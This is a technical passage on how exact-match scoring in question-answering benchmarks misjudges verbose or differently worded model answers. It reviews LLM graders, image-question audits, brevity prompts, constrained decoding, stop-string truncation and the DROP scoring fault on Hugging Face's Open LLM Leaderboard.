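| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | about 14% | "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where "Mestizos" is right |

The first group includes explanations that contained the gold answer word for word, like the sentence about Michael Jordan. These made up 10.1% of all failures, or about 50 answers. Another 11.4% differed from the gold answer by a few words, such as "citizens" versus "ordinary citizens".

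The 10.1% probably understates the effect of length, for two reasons. First, 10 of the 12 systems rarely wrote explanations, so most of the answers couldn't fall into that category. Second, the researchers classified a long answer by only the part that gave the answer. If a long sentence contained a synonym of the gold answer, they filed it under synonyms, even though the extra words alone would have made it fail. The figure therefore covers only answers that would have matched the gold answer if the extra words had been removed.

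### False claims inside long answers

A grader that compares meanings is an obvious alternative when string comparison rejects long answers. Kamalloo and colleagues tried BEM, a small model trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and also asked InstructGPT whether each answer was correct, with the gold answer in the prompt. Both agreed with the human ranking far better than exact match did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.75, but they too often accepted long answers that were wrong.

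The human judges rejected 86 of InstructGPT's answers to the bare questions. Of these, 47 contained claims that the researchers couldn't attribute to any source. When grading those 47 answers, InstructGPT accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT gave a detailed account of Jack Nicholson's win, which happened in 1976.

These false positives changed the ranking. The InstructGPT grader gave 77.1% to InstructGPT without examples and 67.8% to the version with them, while human graders gave them 71.4% and 75.8%. GPT-4 gave both 68.8%. Under such a rule, $f$ in the formula above is no longer close to zero, and is likely to be largest for the models that write the most. A long answer can therefore be scored too low or too high, depending on the rule.

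Long answers also make it harder to determine $a$. A reply may name the right person but get the person's birthplace wrong. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) separate correct answers with accurate additions from correct answers with false ones, and rank the second below even incomplete answers. Their automatic measure scored exact answers above plainly wrong ones 98% of the time, but it distinguished accurate additions from false ones only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator who wants a single value for $a$ must first decide whether a false addition makes the answer wrong.

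### Large gaps among newer text models

InstructGPT is long obsolete, but later models show the same pattern. Ho and colleagues tested eight models with downloadable weights on about 1,000 questions from each of four reading benchmarks. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step, which invites longer replies. The researchers then had another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, decide whether each answer that failed exact match was nevertheless right. These are four of the results on DROP, where most answers are numbers:

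| Model | Exact match (%) | Model grader (%) | Approximate $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 75.3 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 83.3 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 78.3 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 60.6 | 0.002 |

Gemma beat Qwen by almost 32 points on exact match but trailed it by three points according to the grader. Mixtral's exact-match score would suggest very poor reading comprehension. For one question in the study, the gold answer was "2" and a model replied "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made". That reply adds extra words and spells out the number.

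The grader's verdicts had an average correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.22 for exact match. The 0.22 is probably too low, because it comes from a sample of 161 questions on which none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched exactly. The same model matched 61% of the time on one of the four benchmarks and 34% on DROP, so the sample must have contained a far higher share of failures than the full data. The large gaps in the table don't depend on this sample.

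Current models still differ in how closely they follow a format. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) scores answers to linguistics problems by their position in a list, so one missing or shifted line can cause the answers after it to be marked wrong. Light cleaning of the outputs raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, while models with already clean outputs kept the same scores. Most of these losses came from item labels and misplaced line breaks rather than long sentences, but these also turn correct answers into recorded errors.

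Even when two models answer in similar ways, the scoring rule can determine which one ranks higher. In the SQuAD 2.0 test by Sekharan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.45 points on exact match. Claude led 92.81 to 91.67 when answers with the same meaning as a gold answer received credit, and Gemini led 98.02 to 97.96 when answers supported by the passage received credit. These gaps are weak evidence of which model reads better.

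### Questions about images

The largest recent audit covers visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Much like the formula above, *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as depending on both whether the answer's meaning is correct and whether it takes the form the benchmark expects. In one example, a model was shown a photograph of a jet and asked "What airline is this?" It replied "Air France", but the gold answer was "Airfrance", so the benchmark recorded an error.

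The evaluation covered six models and six benchmarks with more than 41,000 questions in total. The four models with downloadable weights ran on the full sets, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on samples of 200 or 500 questions per benchmark. All six were instructed to answer with a single word or phrase. Some of the benchmarks are more lenient than plain exact match. DocVQA and InfographicVQA give partial credit for similar spelling, and the two ChartQA sets allow numbers to be off by 5%.

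A language model, DeepSeek-Chat, regraded more than 37,000 recorded errors. It received the question, the gold answers and the output, but not the picture, and judged whether the output meant the same as a gold answer. People checked 570 of its verdicts. They agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances, and it accepted 95.5% of the answers they considered acceptable. A second grader accepted 33.7% of the errors overall, compared with DeepSeek-Chat's 31.5%, and its results showed almost the same pattern across benchmarks.

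| Benchmark | What the model reads | Errors that were acceptable, four open models | Mean gain in score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | text in photographs | 28–48% | 9.2 points |
| TextVQA | text in photographs | 21–32% | 4.9 points |
| DocVQA | scanned documents | 19–46% | 2.4 points |
| InfographicVQA | infographics | 7–9% | 2.5 points |
| ChartQA, questions by people | charts | 7–14% | 2.8 points |
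| ChartQA, questions by machine | charts | 0–4% | 0.2 points |

Much of the variation follows the type of answer. The grader accepted 39.2% of the recorded errors on questions that require several items and 36.4% where the model has to read out text, compared with 21.4% for codes and 21.1% for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. There are more ways to report what a sign says than to write a number. ChartQA's machine-made questions are mostly numerical, which helps explain why almost all of its recorded errors were real.

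Extra words around the correct answer caused some of the false negatives. One model answered "The women's gym is located in C-5" where the gold answer was "C-5". Other false negatives had little to do with length, such as "Austria and Chile" for a gold answer stored as a list of the two countries.

### Why the share of false errors can mislead

A large share of acceptable errors doesn't necessarily mean that the rule is especially harsh on a model. If false positives are negligible, the share is

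$$\frac{a(1-c)}{1-ac}$$

which rises with $a$ even if $c$ stays the same. On DocVQA, 78% of GPT-5.4's recorded errors were acceptable, against 19% of those from Gemma 3. Yet the benchmark accepted about 96% of GPT-5.4's correct answers and about 97% of Gemma's. GPT-5.4 simply made so few real mistakes that most of what remained was a matter of wording. Its 78% also rests on only nine errors, seven of which were acceptable.

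Wording mismatches matter more as models improve. When a model gets nearly everything right, most of its recorded errors are correct answers that failed exact match because of their wording, and a developer who studies those errors to find weaknesses will learn little about what the model can't do.

### Few changes in rank

Despite these false negatives, the audit hardly changed the order of the four open models. InternVL3 and Llama 3.2, which were next to each other in the rankings, swapped places on TextVQA and DocVQA, where they ended up within 0.2 points of each other. The other four rankings stayed the same.

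The acceptance rates explain the difference from the 2023 study. On ST-VQA they ranged only from 0.87 to 0.92 across the six models, so no model lost much more than the rest. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues they ranged from 0.18 to 0.78. The shared instruction to answer with a word or phrase probably helped keep the ST-VQA rates close together.

Ye and colleagues point out that correction raised ST-VQA scores by an average of 9.2 points, much more than the smallest gap between neighbouring models, 1.4 points, and conclude that small gaps are hard to interpret. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a correction that raised every model's score equally would not change the gaps. The corrections for the open models on ST-VQA differed by up to 3.3 points (from 7.5 to 10.8), which is still more than the smallest gap.

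The similar acceptance rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.8% on TextVQA when the researchers told it to "Provide a brief, exact answer" and 86.8% when they told it to "Reply with only the short exact answer". They attribute the low score to verbose outputs. They acknowledge that a change of prompt can also alter what a model answers, but a 61-point difference on the same pictures and questions is very unlikely to mean that the model read the pictures less accurately.

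### Repairing the output or the gold answers

Ye and colleagues then tested how many of the lost answers simple rules could recover, using 166,731 stored answers from the four open models. One set of rules rewrote the output, for example by cutting "Wednesday, May 3, 2006 at 9:00 a.m." down to "May 3, 2006". Another set widened the gold answers by adding equivalent forms. A third version applied both sets.

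| Repair | Change in overall score | Net answers gained | Right answers newly marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the output | +0.26 points | 432 | 31 |
| Widen the gold answers | +1.06 points | 1,767 | 0 |
| Both | +1.34 points | 2,237 | 4 |

Widening the gold answers helped four times as much as trimming the outputs. Combining the two raised scores most on ChartQA's human-written questions (2.14 points) and on answers with several items (3.61 points). The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from lists of gold answers that are too narrow.

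That conclusion holds for these outputs but may not hold for verbose ones. The models had instructions to answer with a word or phrase, so most outputs had little to trim, and the trimming rules were deliberately cautious. The same experiment could well have the opposite result on replies to bare questions, like those behind InstructGPT's acceptance rate of 0.18.

Even the combined rules recovered only 17.4% of the answers that the grader considered acceptable. Most of the rest would need a rule that recognises paraphrases or alternative names. The combined rules probably also accepted some wrong answers. They rescored about 2,240 recorded errors as correct, but 17.4% of the acceptable answers is only about 2,000, so the grader must have rejected roughly one in ten of the newly accepted answers. The last column of the table doesn't include these cases because it counts only right answers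 that became wrong.

### Short answers that still fail

A correct answer can fail to match even when it is as short as the benchmark requires. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, rejected "the entire limb" because the stored answer was "entire_limb", and rejected a range written with an en dash because the stored version had a hyphen. When the researchers gave the models a list of options for the affected questions, scores rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. They note that picking from a list is easier than recalling an answer, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from removing wording mismatches.

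*PoTRE* (2026) examined a sample of exact-match failures in a reasoning experiment and listed conversational padding, such as "The answer is A", as one of five common causes. Others included equivalent formulas, answers more specific than the stored one ("Aspergillosis" for "Fungal infection") and equivalent numbers (7/5 for 1.4), which would still not match after trimming.

The strongest evidence against blaming length for wrongly rejected answers comes from Pall (2026), *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and Pall scored the same answers by string matching and with a small model as grader. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 12 models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last by string matching, but the grader accepted 93 of the 99 rejected answers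 that it reviewed from that model. After Pall accounted for the type of task and the model, an answer's length did not predict whether the grader would accept it after string matching had rejected it.

That result shouldn't be applied to plain exact match, for two reasons. First, Pall's string rule has a second stage that compares words loosely and gives full marks when one string contains all the words of the other, so extra words often don't lower the score. Second, adjusting for the model removes the differences between verbose and terse models, which are what change a ranking under exact match. Pall's test checks whether, for a given model and task, the longer answers were the ones wrongly rejected, so it doesn't show that a model's general wordiness is harmless.

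Telling a model to be brief reduces these losses but doesn't eliminate them. The image models that lost nine points on ST-VQA had been given such an instruction. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts. They used a stricter prompt, telling the model to give only the final answer, without explanation. Without a search tool, the median output was 13 characters long. With the provider's built-in web search on, it was 353 characters, and 78.1% of the outputs began with "Based on the search results" or similar. Of the outputs that failed exact match, 62.3% contained the gold answer. Some of these may have mentioned it while concluding something else, but turning on search also added text that made many answers fail exact match.

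## Asking for a short answer before scoring

Evaluators can try to prevent these losses by telling the model what form its answer should take or by restricting what it can write. The aim is to raise $c$, the form acceptance rate in the formula above, without changing $a$, the true accuracy, but most of these methods can change both.

### Brevity instructions

The simplest control is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Answer with a single word or phrase", because the question alone doesn't indicate how long the answer should be. The image models in Ye and colleagues' audit received roughly this instruction.

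When a prompt asks for a short answer, the score depends on how well the model follows that instruction as well as on its knowledge, and some models need the instruction more than others. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than Claude Opus 4.8, and developers should ask explicitly for conciseness or a target length. A researcher who ran both models without a length instruction could record a lower exact-match score for Opus 5 that had nothing to do with knowledge.

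Asking for only the answer can also stop the model from working it out. In *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models*, Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026) forced OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, to start with its answer and skip the reasoning. The 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model fell from 84.9% to 16.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but went from 77.2% to 78.0% on multiple-choice common-sense questions. An instruction constrains the model less than this, and some models reason separately before they reply. Still, asking for a short answer is probably much safer on a trivia benchmark than on one like DROP, where the model has to count and subtract.

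### Worked examples

Worked examples improved the wording of InstructGPT's answers far more than their accuracy, but the details of an example matter. In the Last Letter task, a model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on this task with a prompt whose one worked example had two names instead of four. In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt rescored the recorded answers with a strict pattern, which required four letters directly after "answer is", and with a set of looser patterns that also accepted answers like "e-S-S-E". Kurt then ran the model again with a four-name example.

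| Example in the prompt | Strict pattern | Looser patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | 35% | 61% |
| Four names | 65% | 66% |

If the looser patterns roughly measure true accuracy, the better example raised the acceptance rate from 0.57 to 0.98 and accuracy by only five points. The second run also used different software, which may explain part of these increases.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, likewise found that examples helped models keep to a pattern but did little to improve their reasoning. A benchmark with examples in the prompt therefore partly measures imitation. This suits base models, which have little besides the examples to indicate the expected format. It is less fair to a chat model that can answer correctly but reverts to its usual style.

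### A slot for the answer

The evaluator can also let the model write at length and ask it to put the answer in a marked place. The prompt might require a last line beginning "The final answer is", or a reply in JSON, a text format that stores each value under a named field. The scoring script then compares only that answer with the reference answer.

Models often leave the slot out or fill it in badly. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested open-weight models on several such formats and found that only 55.7% of outputs were valid when nothing enforced the format.

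The order of the fields can matter even when the output is valid. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a reason and an answer in JSON. On the Last Letter task, every reply in the provider's JSON mode put the answer first, so the reasoning came too late to improve it.

### Token caps

A cap ends generation after a fixed number of tokens, whereas a stop string ends it at a chosen sequence of characters. With only a cap, the model has no instruction to be brief. If it was going to write "The capital of France is Paris", a cap of five words would cut off the correct answer and leave "The capital of France is".

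A length cap distorts scores more when the model reasons before answering. In one of Hammal and colleagues' examples, the question is how many more candies John has than James. The 13-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 correctly worked out that John has 54 and James has 33, but it reached the cap in the middle of the subtraction. The scoring script took the last number in the output, so it recorded a wrong answer of 33 rather than a missing answer. The base model finished before the cap on 84% of GSM8K problems but only 30% of problems from MATH500, a harder set. The instruction-tuned version finished on 100% and 90%, respectively.

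Caps therefore penalise models that reason at length, most of all on difficult questions. One workaround is to interrupt the reasoning and force an answer. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026), a study of models that analyse the structure of texts, does this after 49,152 tokens of reasoning. The script then always receives an answer, although the model may have had to give it before it finished reasoning.

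### Verbosity and effort settings

Some providers let developers control answer length with a setting outside the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists low, medium (the default) and high verbosity, and advises developers to change the setting rather than rewrite the prompt. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, also lists "xhigh" and "max".

OpenAI describes its verbosity setting as a hint, so "low" is not a word limit. A model could follow it and still answer in a six-word sentence, which exact match would mark wrong.

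The setting described in Anthropic's *Effort* documentation controls how many tokens Claude uses to respond, and works on current models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. It is a poor tool for shortening answers. Anthropic warns that lower effort on Claude Opus 5 reduces thinking without reliably shortening the visible reply. An evaluator who lowers effort to get "Paris" instead of a sentence may get the same sentence after less thinking. These settings are also awkward for comparing models, because there is no reason to expect "low" to mean the same thing at two companies.

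### Constrained decoding

A program that controls generation can make some outputs impossible. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p_C(x_t) = \frac{p(x_t)\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

Here $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. The rules might require valid JSON, or just a whole number.

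Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can't lower the chance of producing the correct string, as long as the rules allow that string and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If the string had probability $P$ before, its new probability is

$$\frac{P}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1.

The proof is correct, but it covers only one exact string, not every way of giving the right answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France would write "The capital is Paris" 80% of the time, "Lyon" 10%, "Paris" 5%, and a wrong sentence beginning with "The" the other 5%. If the rules allow only a bare city name, the probability of "Lyon" rises to two thirds and that of "Paris" to one third. The exact-match score rises from 5% to 33%, consistent with the proof, but the share of replies that name the right city falls from 85% to 33%.

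Masking can also change the model's reasoning, which the proof assumes stays fixed. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano to solve MATH500 problems in XML, another structured format. Without masking, it scored 2.7 points lower than in free text. With masking, it scored 59.4 points lower, because it began to fill the answer slot with placeholders like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem on the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that training for JSON had not carried over to other formats.

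### Do format restrictions lower accuracy?

Tam and colleagues started the argument by testing five models on reasoning and classification tasks. They compared free-text answers with answers given under format instructions or in JSON mode. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on the reasoning tasks but often did no harm on classification, where JSON mode clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 diseases.

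Here are the GSM8K results, with the share of JSON replies that the team's script could not parse:

| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, required fields | Parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

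Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses, citing Llama 3 8B on the Last Letter task, where such errors were rare but the gap was 38 points. This argument doesn't hold for all of their GSM8K results. Claude's 63-point fall is close to its parsing error rate, so it was probably mostly due to output the parser couldn't read. Parsing errors can't explain GPT-3.5's 27-point fall.

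Kurt works for .txt, which makes software for constrained decoding, and so has an interest in the outcome. But one of Kurt's objections is hard to dismiss. The free-text and JSON conditions used different prompts, and one of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or describe any tool. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored 78% against 77% for free text on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects.

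These results are good evidence against a large loss for that model, but weak evidence for the improvement Kurt claims, since four points on the 150 Last Letter questions is a difference of six answers. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a second reply, agrees that the original study had major flaws but does not dismiss the worry.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking a model for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, in four formats. For the six models with downloadable weights, asking alone lowered accuracy on mathematics, science and logic by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by a further 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

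Length may explain part of the loss in accuracy. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, and right answers most often became wrong where the format changed the output's length most, in either direction. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss but used roughly twice as many tokens. Of four commercial models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy when a format was requested but not enforced.

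Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt causes most of the drop in accuracy, but found that constraining the final answer helps. With the prompt and reasoning held fixed, the constraint raised Qwen3.5-9B's Last Letter score from 86.8% to 89.9%.

The different scoring rules probably explain much of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if the script couldn't extract it, so enforcing a format could raise scores just by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted replies and used a model to grade mathematics, so enforcing a format had fewer extraction failures to fix. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the model information about the answer, for example that it had exactly four letters. These content restrictions produced gains of up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than format rules alone.

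Estimates of how much strict formats hurt accuracy vary widely. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one experiment in which they lowered scores by up to 8.7 points and another analysis that found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Most of the reported losses come from reasoning tasks. A strict format is less likely to hurt accuracy when the model only has to recall a name, although these experiments barely tested that.

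### Constraining only the ending

If reasoning inside a format causes the trouble, one compromise is to constrain only the end of the output. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason freely until it writes a chosen trigger token, then enforces the format.

Hammal and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't need a trigger, which ordinary constrained decoding can't provide. If the rule is "any text, followed by 'The answer is:' and a number", every token is allowed at every step because it could be part of the free text. The rule only stops the model from ending before it has written the required line. In early tests, models that didn't write the line unprompted kept generating until they reached the cap.

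Their simplest solution is a pipeline. The model finishes its reply normally, the program removes the end marker, and constrained decoding adds the final line. A more elaborate method drafts an ending while the model is still writing. At each step the program computes

$$\Delta = \max_{v} \log p(v) - \max_{v \in S} \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of $v$ as the next token and $S$ is the set of tokens that can start the required ending. A small $\Delta$ means that this is a natural place to stop reasoning and answer. If $\Delta$ is smaller than it was where the current draft began, the program drops the draft and starts a new one. When the model finishes or reaches the cap, the program can return either the last draft or the one with the smallest $\Delta$.

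These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The first three tests are mathematics and the last two are multiple choice.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | SVAMP | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 84.9 | 38.0 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Pipeline | 87.7 | 38.2 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 |
| Last draft | 87.7 | 39.2 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Draft with smallest $\Delta$ | 38.0 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |

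The paper's claim of guaranteed extraction without a loss of accuracy is fair for the "last draft" method. Over 20 combinations of model and test, the version in the table scored below free generation only once, by 0.1 points. A variant that computed $\Delta$ from plain probabilities instead of logarithms did about as well. The pipeline scored below free generation twice, by at most 0.6 points, and it can still reach the cap before the final line. Choosing the smallest $\Delta$ badly hurt accuracy in mathematics because it tended to stop the reasoning too early.

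Some of the gains come from correcting scoring errors. In one example, the model wrote "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", and the script extracted 96. Adding "The answer is: 576" fixed the score without changing the solution.

The team tested only OLMo 2, on answers that are numbers, letters or formulas. A rule for recognizing numbers is easy to write, but no such rule can determine that the gold answer is "Paris" and not "the city of Paris". For names and phrases, this method therefore locates the answer but doesn't determine its exact wording.

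### Closed lists of answers

A list of allowed answers settles the wording. *AusClinBench* moved to lists because exact match was rejecting correct answers. The benchmark asks every question twice, once alone and once with the relevant rule of clinical policy, and the author found the rejected answers by checking questions that had been marked wrong both times.

Eleven questions became multiple choice, two at first and then nine more. The wrong options came from earlier model answers or from real alternatives in the same rule, and were listed with the right one in alphabetical order. On the nine questions, cases in which a model was wrong both times fell from 107 to 16. Ignoring capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have removed only 25 of the 107.

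On one question, the share of models that answered correctly without the rule rose from 0% to 96% (27 of 28 models). The author suggests that the models may have given the right answer all along in different words, or that the list may have made the question easier. Blind guessing can't plausibly explain the rise, because the chance of guessing a converted answer was at most 25%, which would give about seven correct models. But a model that couldn't have produced the answer might still identify it in the list or rule out the alternatives.

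Some converted questions were still hard with the lists. On another question, no model chose the right option without the rule. On a third, 13 of 28 models wrongly chose "no exception applies" even when given the rule, although the text allowed for "exceptional circumstances".

*AusClinBench* corrects for guessing by converting each question's score $s$ (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise) to

$$\frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

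where $g$ is the chance of a random correct answer. With four options, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an adjusted average of 47%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, so it doesn't remove the advantage of recognising an answer over recalling it. To measure that advantage, an evaluator could ask for the answer in free text first, have a person judge it by meaning, and only then show the list.

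## Cutting the output at a line break, punctuation mark or word limit

Some extra text survives even a clear instruction. An evaluator can let the model write it anyway and have the scoring script keep only the beginning of the output. The script works like this:

1. The model generates an output.
2. The script finds the first stop string, for example a line break or a comma, and deletes everything from that point on. Under a word limit, it keeps the first $k$ words instead.
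3. It normalises what is left, along with the gold answers.
4. It compares the two, usually by exact match.

The exact-match score is then $\mathrm{EM}(t(o), G)$, where $t(o)$ is the part of the output $o$ that the script keeps and $G$ is the set of gold answers.

The cut has to come before normalisation, because normalisation deletes punctuation and turns line breaks into spaces, leaving no stop strings to find. The cut applies only to the output, not to the gold answers.

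These rules depend on the answer coming first, with a stop string between it and the filler and none inside the answer. Base models fit this pattern well. Given a prompt of worked examples, a base model writes "Paris", starts a new line and continues with another question, because the prompt was one question after another. The pattern is less reliable in chat models. In Poddar and colleagues' sample, about 19% of replies did not begin with the answer, and cutting such a reply may delete the answer and keep the filler.

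### Six outputs and three stop strings

The table shows the effect of each stop string, applied separately, on six correct outputs. The gold answer is "Paris" for the first three and the full output for the others. \n stands for a line break.

| Output | No cut | First line break | First full stop | First comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris\nIt is the capital | no match | Paris: match | unchanged: no match | unchanged: no match |
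| Sure!\nParis | no match | Sure!: no match | unchanged: no match | unchanged: no match |
| The answer is Paris. | no match | unchanged: no match | The answer is Paris: no match | unchanged: no match |
| Washington, D.C. | match | unchanged: match | Washington, D: no match | Washington: no match |
| J. K. Rowling | match | unchanged: match | J: no match | unchanged: match |
| 12.25 | match | unchanged: match | 12: no match | unchanged: match |

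Cutting at a line break works best here, giving four matches compared with three for the uncut outputs. Cutting at a comma gives two, and cutting at a full stop gives none. Cutting at whichever of the three comes first gives only one.

These examples show the drawbacks of cutting at a full stop or comma, but such cuts do help with outputs like "Paris. It is the capital of France" and "Paris, the capital of France". Cutting off the end of an output can't fix "The answer is Paris", because the extra words come before the answer.

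Each stop string damages particular types of answer:

| Stop string | Answers it shortens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | decimals, initials, abbreviations | "St. Louis" becomes "St" |
| Comma | full dates, large numbers, lists, places with a region | "July 4, 1776" becomes "July 4" |
| Colon | clock times, titles with a subtitle | "9:30" becomes "9" |
| Line break | lists with one item per line | "Red\nWhite\nBlue" becomes "Red" |

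An evaluator can estimate this damage before running any model by counting the gold answers that contain a stop string. If a share $q$ of the questions have only gold answers that contain one, and the text the script keeps is never a gold answer, no model can score above $1 - q$ on exact match. A long list of gold answers helps only if it includes the truncated text. TriviaQA's Wikipedia aliases might well include "Washington", but they are unlikely to include "J" for the author of *Harry Potter*.

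Cutting the gold answers in the same way would make "12.25" match again, but the wrong answer "12.9" would match too, since both would become "12". A cut can create false positives even when the gold answers are left whole. A script that cuts at commas marks "Paris, Texas" correct when the gold answer is "Paris", and one that cuts at full stops marks "12.9" correct when the gold answer is "12".

### The LLaMA rule

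A well-known version of the rule comes from the appendix of *LLaMA* (2023), which tested the first LLaMA models on the open version of Natural Questions and on TriviaQA's development set. The models generated the most probable token at each step. The researchers extracted each answer by "stopping at the first line break, final dot or comma", then applied the usual normalisation and exact match.

The word "final" makes the rule ambiguous. The script may cut the answer at the first full stop, which would reduce "J. K. Rowling" to "J". Or it may cut only at the full stop that ends the answer, which would keep the name but require some way to tell an initial from the end of a sentence.

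*Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) uses a simpler version. It prompts the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 32 example question-answer pairs from TriviaQA, keeps the text up to the first line break, comma or full stop, and scores it by exact match. This rule always shortens "Washington, D.C." to "Washington".

The prompt in the LLaMA appendix suggests that most answers were cut at the line break. It begins with "Answer these questions:" and puts each question on a line starting with "Q:" and each answer on a line starting with "A:". The example answers, "Frank Sinatra", "House", "Charles Darwin" and "Turkey", contain no punctuation. A base model that copies this layout ends its answer with a line break, so cutting at a full stop or comma matters only when the model starts to write a sentence or the answer itself contains one of those marks.

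Many evaluators take such rules from software rather than writing their own. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs models on many benchmarks. Its settings file for each benchmark lists the stop strings under "until".

The lm-evaluation-harness guide *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that a line break written as \n in that file must be in double quotation marks. In single quotation marks, the program reads it as a backslash followed by the letter n. Ordinary answers don't contain those two characters, so the program cuts nothing, and any extra questions a base model invents stay in the scored answer.

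### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-documented failure of a stop string happened on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran the same tests on every model. In autumn 2023, the leaderboard team announced in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) that it had added three benchmarks from EleutherAI's harness, including DROP, and run them on more than 2,000 models.

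Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post, written about three weeks after the launch, describes an investigation into DROP scores that looked wrong. The team had expected models that did well on the leaderboard's four original benchmarks to do well on DROP too. A few did, but the overwhelming majority scored below 10 out of 100 on token F1. Falcon 180B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored much lower than expected from their other results.

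Researchers at Zeno helped the team look through the outputs of five models. They found that no model had got any decimal answer right, and that good models that generated long outputs had lower F1 scores than expected. Both patterns pointed to the stop string, because the harness ended each DROP answer at the first full stop.

Cutting the output at the first full stop also cuts decimals, so a correct answer of "12.25" becomes "12". DROP gives no F1 credit when the numbers don't match, so the shortened answer scores zero on both exact match and F1.

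When the answer is a whole number, cutting the output at the first full stop leaves extra text after the answer. A good base model copies the layout of the examples, so it writes the answer, leaves a blank line and starts a new passage, which continues until the end of its first sentence. One user reported in the discussion under clefourrier's announcement that Mistral 7B had correctly answered the first question in the dataset with "10" and then begun a passage about the New Orleans Hornets basketball team. The script scored the whole output. The user proposed cutting at the word "Passage:" instead.

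### A number followed by a line break

A fault in DROP's normalisation made things worse. DROP's script converts numbers to a standard form, so that "10" and "10.0" count as equal, but a line break after the number prevents the conversion. Hugging Face works through the output "10\n\nPassage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360", for which the gold answer was "10":

1. The script splits the text at spaces and hyphens. A line break is neither, so "10\n\nPassage:" stays in one piece.
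2. It removes punctuation, which leaves "10\n\nPassage".
3. It converts every piece that it can read as a number. The gold answer becomes "10.0", but "10\n\nPassage" isn't a number and stays as it is.
4. It removes articles and replaces the line breaks with spaces. The output becomes "10 passage 2011.0 census recorded population of 1001360.0".

The script then compares the words in the output, which contains "10", with the gold answer, "10.0". No words match, so the correct answer scores zero.

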